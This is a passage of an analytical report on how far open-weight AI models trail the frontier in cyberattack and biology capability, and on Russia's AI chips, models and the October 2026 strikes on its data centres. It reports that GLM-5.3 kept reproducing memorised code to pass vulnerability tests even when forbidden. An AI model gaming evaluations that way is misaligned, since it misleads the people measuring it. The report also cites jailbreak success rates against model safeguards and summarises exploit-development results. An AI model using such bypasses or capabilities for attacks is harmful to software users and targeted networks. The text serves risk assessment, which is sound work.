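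A model's lag behind the frontier can differ by months from one skill to another. Kimi K3 was at the frontier in writing efficient code for AI chips, but on a set of very hard mathematics problems it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot's own announcement covered 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested vision or agentic work and none concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Measuring the lag in dangerous capabilities therefore requires separate tests.

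Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, gives one reason the gap varies by skill. The leading American companies pay very large sums for new reinforcement learning environments, and followers, many of them Chinese, buy these later at a steep discount. Followers can therefore keep up on any skill for which someone can build and sell an environment. Lambert expects open models to struggle more in law, accounting and health care, where the data are more private. The data relevant to weapons work are presumably even more private.

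Tuning to benchmarks makes open models' lag behind closed ones look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?* measures the lag on each test as the time between the first closed model passing a given score and the first open model doing so. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests, whose questions developers can see, and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

That difference may be somewhat overstated. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower scores. OpenAI also had access to most problems in one of the private mathematics benchmarks, and some closed models may have gained from exposure to another private test. On the other hand, developers train on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks even when they have not seen the questions, so the gap may be larger in real work. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 might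 outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

Analysts disagree even about whether open models are catching up with closed ones or falling further behind. Cloutier and colleagues divide the record into three eras and find that the time open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era fell by about half from one era to the next. It was 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for the agentic models that followed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* also finds a shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 to between 2 and 3.5 months for leading releases in 2026. The 17-benchmark analysis, by contrast, finds that the gap was smallest when DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025 and has grown since.

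| Comparison | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight models, October 2025 | ECI | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months (4–14) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.5 months |
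| scaling01, Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Progress Index | 3 months |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Progress Index | 6 months |

Nearly all these figures also understate the lag because they count from public release, and developers have their models earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Counted from the end of training, the first downloadable model to surpass GPT-4 took about 23 months instead of 16. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, and selected outsiders had it from April 7, but the public had nothing comparable until Claude Fable 5 came out in June. Followers also finish their models some time before publishing them, which offsets part of the bias.

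The release date is an appropriate starting point for estimating how long a capability takes to become available to everyone after the public first sees it. If the aim is to estimate how long the leaders had the capability to themselves and could use it for defence, the date of first internal use is better.

The private tests seem closest to how a state would use a downloaded model on its own problems. If so, six to ten months is a more realistic lag to plan for than two or three, though Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared after the private-test analysis and may have shortened the lag.

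### Whether developers will keep releasing weights

Anyone who relies on downloadable models depends on a few companies' decisions to release them. Meta, which did the most to open this route, offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through an API, a paid online interface. Some Chinese companies have also become more restrictive. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (September 2025), Qwen 3.6 Plus (spring 2026) and Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) as available only by API. MiniMax released M2.5 without restrictions in February 2026 but published M2.7 a month later under a non-commercial licence. This licence protects MiniMax's revenue when companies obey the law, but it would do little to stop a weapons programme from using the model.

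So far, competition has limited the effect of these moves. Qwen 3.6 Plus scores 149 on ECI, and within three weeks Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 152. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Moonshot sold access to that model and promised the weights for November 4. The delay was only 12 days, but a company could easily make it longer. Moonshot is not the only possible supplier, however. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) names Xiaomi and DeepSeek among the rivals whose models K3.1 Pro had overtaken.

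Developers keep models closed mostly for commercial reasons. Training costs keep rising, and a developer that gives away its best model lets other companies sell access to it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. It predicts that their use will grow in repetitive, automated work, which would attract investment, but suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users.

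Raschka's figures suggest that without any Chinese open-weight models, the best downloadable model in December 2026 would have been Amazon Ergo, and the lag would have been about six months instead of three. If Chinese and American companies both stopped releasing open weights, the lag would grow by a month every month. Existing weights would still be available, so a state that needed only a capability that Kimi K3.1 Pro already has would not be affected.

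## Tests of dangerous capabilities in downloadable models

Government institutes and security companies now test open-weight models directly for dangerous capabilities, but they have published far more about cyberattack than about biology. For cyberattack, the usual comparison is with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's limited release of April 2026.

### Mythos Preview as a threshold

An attack on software usually needs a vulnerability (a flaw in the code) and an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the owner would not allow. According to IAPS's think-tank briefing *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, the model combined four vulnerabilities to escape a browser's sandbox (the sealed area where the browser runs untrusted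 code) and gain more control of the computer. Anthropic said this would have taken security experts weeks.

That ability to combine flaws was a main reason for the limited release. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic worried most that the model could turn vulnerabilities into building blocks and join them into complete attacks. Through its Project Glasswing programme, the company gave access to selected defenders, mostly large technology firms, so they could repair their software first.

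The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network that requires 32 steps to take over. It was the first model to complete them all, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a second network, which no earlier model had taken over.

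Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and puts Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, since GPT-5.5 had similar scores and its release had caused no catastrophe. Some of the comparisons that found the two models equal used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

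Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development, and Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding vulnerabilities. In May, reports of severe vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million of free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, and raised four false alarms. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Exploit development is the better threshold for judging downloadable models because states may already have had much of the ability to find flaws before April 2026.

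### How far behind AISI found open-weight models

In July 2026, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public comparison of open and closed models. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and concluded that they performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

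Part of the evidence came from 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a known flaw, breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for those with one to three years in the field, 19 for those with three to ten, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

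The open models did worse in long attacks. AISI tested them on The Last Ones, the same 32-step network it used for Mythos Preview. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to get through it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags in long attacks.

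AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long operation. The comparison probably understates the open models' capabilities slightly, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

AISI also warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched all came out before those jumps.

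The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which rates the model's cyber ability as equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and scores how much control its exploits achieve. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Claude Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

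### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, got further. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts.

| Model | Release | Average steps out of 32 | Attempts completed | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026, limited | 22 in first test | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | 57% |
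| GLM-5.2 (open) | June 2026 | 11 | – | 21–24% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 32% |

Measured by average steps completed, Kimi K3 was about five months behind, roughly level with Opus 4.6. Measured by complete successes, it was only three months behind Mythos Preview, but it succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos Preview three times, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was much clearer in exploit development, where Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome in ExploitBench. The best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

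The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete an attack in the company's suite of simulated multi-stage attacks, on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025. But it had no confirmed success in open-ended research on real software. Irregular says the model already has the basic security knowledge and attributes the remaining gap mainly to poor reliability over long operations.

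Zhipu AI's next model, GLM-5.3, is the most capable open-weight model at hacking that these evaluators have described in detail. The company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks in August because of the model's hacking ability (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). GLM-5.2 had completed none. Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

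Anthropic considers the Mythos threshold crossed. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, which develops GLM-5.3, so its judgement needs outside support. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives only partial support. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The two assessments are compatible if GLM-5.3 can carry out the same kind of attack as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often.

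Forecasts of when a downloadable model will fully match Mythos Preview depend on how they account for the jump of April 2026. IAPS applied the general seven-month lag of Chinese models and expected a match by November 2026 or sooner. But if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, and open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind that trend, the match would come between March and June 2027. The earlier date looks more plausible now than it did in the summer, because open-weight models have also begun to make jumps. IAPS expected Chinese models to reach the level of Opus 4.6 in September, but GLM-5.2 reached it on most of the tests in June.

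### Safeguards and the filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The safeguards on these models would hardly slow a state down. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop exploits in ten technical tasks. In Anthropic's simulated tests of GLM-5.3, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anyone who has the weights can also remove a model's refusals entirely.

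A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the skill. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Filtering doubled the failure rate, but the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33%. Much of the skill evidently comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot could not remove without making the product much less useful. A state with experienced hackers could also try to train the missing knowledge back in, at a small fraction of the cost of building the model.

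### From a test score to a working attack

A model can score well without using the skill that a test is meant to measure. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original program can spot what the testers changed, but in a real attack there is usually no clean original to compare against. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 kept reproducing remembered code even when Irregular had forbidden it. Closed models also rely on memory in this way, so the problem affects absolute scores more than the lag between downloadable and closed models.

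The simulated networks are easier to attack than most real targets. Nobody defends The Last Ones, the attacker loses nothing by setting off an alarm, and its designers made sure a route to the goal exists. The model also starts with a foothold inside the network. AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's one success that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone gives it that foothold. ExploitBench likewise gives the model the vulnerability, which a real attacker must first find or buy.

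An experiment by Epoch AI came closer to real conditions. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used them to work out the underlying flaws and build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, within 48 hours and for about $1,000 each. For the latest versions, it also needed a second, unpublished vulnerability.

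This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because millions of people use Firefox. It also gives an idea of how much work is needed besides running the model. The researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox experiments, including building a realistic test environment, before reaching a cost of $1,000 per attack. They spent a similar amount on Chrome without success. A state's hackers could afford this, but they would still have to choose targets, lure victims to the page and avoid detection.

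Tests can understate the danger too. IAPS notes that results on AISI's networks improved by up to 59% when the evaluators allowed ten times as many tokens, and that smaller models have completed other simulated networks with purpose-built software. Attackers were already benefiting from models weaker than Mythos Preview. Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude in 2025 to automate 80 to 90% of an operation, and in early 2026 a single attacker reportedly used AI to break into nine Mexican government organisations. A state with experienced hackers can therefore benefit from a downloadable model well before the model can complete an attack alone.

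### Biology

Biology tests of open-weight models often measure willingness to answer more than skill. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct. On the GPQA science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%, so public science tests of this kind show little difference between an open model and the best closed one.

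The nonprofit SaferAI tested skill more directly and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that could be used for either medicine or weapons.

Open-weight models had looked less worrying a year earlier. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that this version still did worse than the closed model o3 and was at most slightly better in biology than existing open-weight models.

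But o3 had already outscored experts on written virology questions. Götting and colleagues' *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) covers practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access got 22% right on questions chosen to suit their specialities, and o3 got 44%. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 as similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a much later model than o3, so a state can probably now download a model that knows as much virology as o3.

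Good advice does not necessarily lead to success in the laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks resembling the work of producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the group with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and a pooled estimate gave it a 1.4-fold advantage, but the uncertainty range of 0.7 to 2.6 is also consistent with no benefit.

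The trial had so few successes in either group that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The models it used are also now well over a year old. The trial is better evidence about amateurs than about Russia, Iran or North Korea, because it tested novices and a state weapons programme would employ trained biologists. They would need less help with basic technique and might gain more from a model that can suggest why an experiment failed.

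Specialised biological models need far less compute than language models. Evo 2, which an American academic team released with open weights in 2025, learned from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. Its smaller version has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 2.4 trillion DNA letters. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 10^23 FLOP, which is a two-hundredth of GPT-4's training compute and about what 32 H100s can do in 90 days.

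In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) adapted that version and an older Evo model to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. These viruses cannot infect people. Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. The work also depended on specialists who could guide the models and test the results. A hostile programme would therefore need suitable data and skilled biologists.

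## Russia's compute and models

Russia has a stronger technology industry than Iran or North Korea. The search company Yandex and the state-owned bank Sber both train large language models from scratch. They have disclosed only a small number of old chips, and they keep secret what they have bought since Western sanctions tightened in February 2022.

### Known and reported chips

Yandex has three supercomputers for machine learning, called Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov. The largest, Chervonenkis, has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips and ranked 19th on the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in November 2021, according to Yandex's *Supercomputers*. An A100 performs about a third as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so Chervonenkis is equivalent to about 500 H100s. The other two are smaller and also use A100s. If they have about 1,100 each, the three machines together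 are equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100s.

All three began operating in 2020 or 2021. By June 2026 they had fallen to 101st, 134th and 161st place in the Top500, according to Мироненко (2026), *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках*. Kazakhstan's national supercomputer has ranked higher, at 86th (gov.kz's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 100 supercomputers in the world*). But the Top500 covers only machines whose owners submit results, and a Russian company that has got chips past the sanctions has good reason not to submit any.

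Sber's listed machines, Christofari and Christofari Neo, probably add a few hundred H100-equivalents. The bank may have bought far more since. *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025) cites an anonymous expert with close ties to Sber's AI team, who said the bank had gathered about 9,000 GPUs since February 2022. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which published the article, could not confirm the number, and the type of chip is unknown. The GPUs would be equivalent to about 2,800 H100s if they were all A100s, and 9,000 if they were all H100s. By comparison, Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 GPUs in 2024.

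Universities have smaller systems. T-invariant's *Sunny peak of Sparrow Hills* (2024) describes the secrecy around Moscow State University's AI supercomputer, whose users include laboratories doing "dual-use" (civilian and military) research. Shilov's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online* apparently describes the same machine. "AI petaflops" is a marketing unit, and 400 of them could mean 100 to 400 H100-equivalents, depending on how the figure was calculated. HSE University in Moscow plans to start a new AI cluster by the end of 2026.

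| Chips | Date | H100-equivalents | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis (Yandex) | 2021 | 500 | good; owner's specification |
| Galushkin and Lyapunov (Yandex) | 2020–2021 | about 700 | fair; chip type known, number estimated |
| Christofari and Christofari Neo (Sber) | 2019–2021 | a few hundred | fair; rough estimate |
| Moscow State University | 2023 | 100–400 | poor; advertised speed only |
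| Sber's reported purchases | 2022–early 2025 | 2,800–9,000 | poor; one anonymous expert |

The total is roughly 4,500 to 11,000 H100-equivalents, or at most 2,000 without the purchases reported by the anonymous expert. Even the highest figure is less than a tenth of 1% of the world's AI compute. That much compute could still repeat GPT-4's training run in under two months if all the chips worked together, but they can't because they belong to different institutions in different cities.

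### GigaChat as evidence of Sber's purchases

Sber's language models, called GigaChat, suggest that the bank does have many undisclosed chips. In November 2025 it released the weights of GigaChat Ultra Preview, as reported by Hipolito (2025), in *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media*. The model has 702 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are active for each token. Accounts of how much text Sber trained it on conflict. SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, an entry in a software directory, gives 14 trillion tokens, while immers.cloud's *GigaChat3-702B-A36B-preview*, from a company that rents out servers, gives over 20 trillion. The usual rule of thumb then yields

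6 × 36 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 3.0×10^24 FLOP

6 × 36 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 4.3×10^24 FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about that much compute, which would occupy 1,000 to 1,400 H100s for 90 days. Sber's listed machines would have needed at least seven months.

Sber trained the next version, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, entirely in FP8, an 8-bit number format, according to its model card. The A100 has no hardware support for FP8, but the H100, which reached the market after Nvidia had stopped supplying Russia, does. So unless Sber trained the model abroad or on very recent Chinese chips, it must have obtained at least several hundred chips of the H100's generation despite the sanctions. This makes the report of 9,000 GPUs more believable but does not confirm the number.

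### Supply routes and their limits

Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC cut off Russia soon after the invasion of Ukraine. According to Dobrynin, Russian companies now rely on resellers in countries such as Kazakhstan, and these resellers can't get chips quickly or in large numbers. Nvidia also refuses to honour the warranty on chips that reach Russia this way, so a buyer needs spares. The higher price is less of a problem than assembling several thousand identical chips and their networking equipment from small shipments. In the earlier example, paying double delayed a state by only about six months.

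Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend are the most obvious alternative. At the end of 2024, Vladimir Putin told the government and Sber to cooperate more closely with China on AI. But Dobrynin reports that Chinese and Indian companies are wary of selling to Russia because they fear being sanctioned. China also has too few good chips for its own developers, who have smuggled in hundreds of thousands. Russian buyers would compete with these developers for Huawei's output and would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

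Domestic production is unlikely to help for many years. Russian companies have designed processors, but no Russian factory can make anything like an A100. KCSI, a centre for intelligence studies at King's College London, puts China's chip production at 13 times Russia's and that of the United States at 33 times Russia's. The gap with the United States is much wider in installed AI compute, at least 1,000-fold on the figures above.

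Renting chips abroad would avoid the import problem, but the provider could close the account at any time. Nebius, one of the world's larger providers, has Russian origins. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, set it up in the Netherlands, and it now supplies AI computing power to Microsoft. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, argues that no company in Russia could get such a contract, partly because of sanctions and partly because clients would not trust the Russian state with their data. The AI industry was also struggling to get enough electricity even before the strikes of October 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

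### Foreign weights and foreign designs

Many Russian models are foreign models with extra training. Sber researchers wrote in *GigaChat Family* (2025) that most of the best open models for Russian were multilingual ones, such as Alibaba's Qwen and France's Mistral, or Russian adaptations of them. *T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes a typical case. Its developers started from Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had trained on about 36 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 40 billion, about a nine-hundredth as many. Yandex built its Alice AI LLM, introduced in October 2025, by training Qwen3-235B on several trillion more tokens.

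Both Yandex and Sber have since trained large models from scratch using published Chinese designs. Sber describes its 702-billion-parameter model as "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained on Sber's own collection of text (*GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B)*). That collection includes about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data, according to the model card of *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, which does not identify the models that generated them. If some were foreign, part of GigaChat's ability also comes from distillation.

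Yandex gives a much fuller account in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), its technical report on a model it trained from scratch and released as open weights. The model combines two components from Moonshot's Kimi models with DeepSeek's method for dividing work among the parts of a mixture-of-experts network. It also uses Muon, an optimiser that earlier research found could halve training compute. The whole project took about six months.

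To see which changes helped most, Yandex trained four versions in shorter runs of 2 trillion tokens each, starting from a Qwen design and older data. The average test score rose from 63.0 to 67.0 with the new data, then to 68.6 with the new architecture and to 69.1 with better training settings. New data accounted for almost two-thirds of the improvement, which fits Patel and Han's finding that better data mattered more than better model recipes. Yandex could select much of that data from its own search engine's index, an advantage few mid-tier states have.

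The report also gives an idea of how limited Yandex's compute was. Yandex's best filter for factual web pages would have needed over 200,000 chip-hours to process the whole collection, or about five days on all of Chervonenkis. Yandex instead built a series of lighter filters that cut the compute needed by a factor of more than ten. It also had models rewrite factual pages in several styles, which helps a new model remember the facts, but had enough compute to do this for only about 30% of the pages.

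| Model | Date | Parameters, total / active | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat-A3B (Sber) | described June 2025 | 20 billion / 3.3 billion | 9.5 trillion | 1.9×10^23 | 0.01 |
| Alice AI LLM (Yandex) | October 2025 | 235 billion / 22 billion | several trillion, added to Qwen's | 1.3×10^23 per trillion added | – |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (Sber) | November 2025 | 702 billion / 36 billion | 14–20 trillion | 3.0–4.3×10^24 | 0.14–0.2 |
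| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra (Sber) | July 2026 | 432 billion / 28 billion | undisclosed | – | – |
| AliceAI-Foundation (Yandex) | November 2026 | 80 billion / 3 billion | 18 trillion | 3.3×10^23 | 0.016 |

Yandex's new model took about a tenth as much compute to train as Sber's largest. At 40% of the chips' maximum speed, the Chervonenkis supercomputer could have trained it in about three weeks. Training would have taken longer in practice, because small mixture-of-experts models rarely use chips that efficiently.

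### How far behind Russian models are

Most of the published scores come from the developers. Sber's researchers reported that GigaChat 2 MAX, a closed model from March 2025, scored 0.67 on a set of Russian-language tests, ahead of GPT-4o at 0.64 and just behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.68. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, thought the open GigaChat models scored poorly and doubted the closed models' scores. In February 2025, Dobrynin cited an outside ranking that put Sber's model 12th and Yandex's 17th out of 44.

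The best Russian model with detailed scores is GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, which Sber released in July 2026 (Ведомости's *«Сбер» представил новую флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026)). On 15 tests chosen by Sber, it averaged 60.1, while DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, averaged 61.0. The two scored similarly on fixing bugs in real software, with 43% and 45%. Terminal-Bench 2 tests longer tasks at the command line, which are closer to what a hacker needs than bug fixing is. On that test, GigaChat got 13% and DeepSeek 29%.

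Russia's best model of July 2026, GigaChat, was probably about one and a half to two years behind the frontier. DeepSeek-V3.2, with which Sber compared it, scores 146 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, almost level with OpenAI's o3 of April 2025. A matching score would put GigaChat only 15 months behind, but DeepSeek's score most likely reflects its reasoning mode. GigaChat answers without reasoning at length, and the version of DeepSeek-V3.2 in Sber's comparison apparently did the same. GigaChat's level is more plausibly between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130, June 2024) and o1 (141, December 2024).

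Even the low end of that range is above GPT-4's score of 126, so Russia has very probably trained a GPT-4-level model domestically. Russia was missing from the earlier counts of such developers because GigaChat has no score on the index and took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. According to Ведомости's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026), Sber announced a newer generation, GigaChat 4, on November 26, 2026. This generation may have narrowed the gap.

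Yandex's new model is harder to rank because the company published scores only for the base model. It beat the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash on two sets of factual questions in Russian, both written by Yandex, but it scored 79% on English trivia, while DeepSeek's model scored 89%. In mathematics and programming, it roughly matched a Qwen model that has less than half as many total parameters but the same number of active ones.

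A downloaded model would serve a Russian weapons programme or hacking unit better than any of these Russian models. The best open-weight model in December 2026 was about three months behind the frontier, while the Russian models were a year and a half or more behind. Russian intelligence evidently agrees. According to KCSI, security researchers found that APT28, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, had built malware that used a Qwen model to generate commands during an attack. The unit used a copy hosted by the American company Hugging Face rather than running the model itself. Russian state hackers have also used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Some opened ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses and used each for only one conversation, which made them harder to detect.

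### The strikes of October 2026

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit five Russian data centres in eleven days. The dates in the table come from an Associated Press report published by Fortune, *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026). The locations of the supercomputers come from a T-invariant investigation published by Meduza, *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026).

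| Date | Place | Owner | Known AI equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Sasovo | Yandex | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
| October 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | none disclosed; Yandex's largest data centre |
| October 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Galushkin |
| October 14 | Balakovo | Sber | an "AI hub", contents undisclosed |
| October 18 | St Petersburg | VK, owner of Russia's main social network | none disclosed |

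The sites held roughly 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times. Their share of the country's AI compute was probably much larger, since they housed all three of Yandex's supercomputers. Banking, taxi and cloud services failed across the country, and some courts had to postpone hearings. Yandex had practised for the loss of one of its six data centres but lost three in four days. By November 10 it had restored about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data, and the other 3% could not be recovered.

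Experts first assumed that the supercomputers were badly damaged. Yandex cools its servers with filtered outside air, and four specialists told T-invariant that the fans had probably drawn in soot from the fires. Soot conducts electricity, so it can short-circuit the boards, and it also corrodes metal. The specialists thought cleaning could take months and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years. Yandex had begun installing liquid cooling, which protects servers better, but they doubted that it had finished.

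On October 26, Yandex said that all three machines were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites (Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026)). No outsider has confirmed this, and Yandex has an interest in reassuring customers, but the specialists had not seen the machines either. If Yandex is right, it lost time rather than chips. It was still setting the machines up at the time of the statement, and The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) gives no date for their return to service. Kommersant reported that full repairs to the data centres could take up to six months.

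Even less is known about Sber, which probably has more chips than Yandex. It has said little about the damage at Balakovo, and it is unclear whether the chips that trained GigaChat were there. Sber announced GigaChat 4 six weeks after the attack, but it could have finished training the model before then.

### Large clusters as targets

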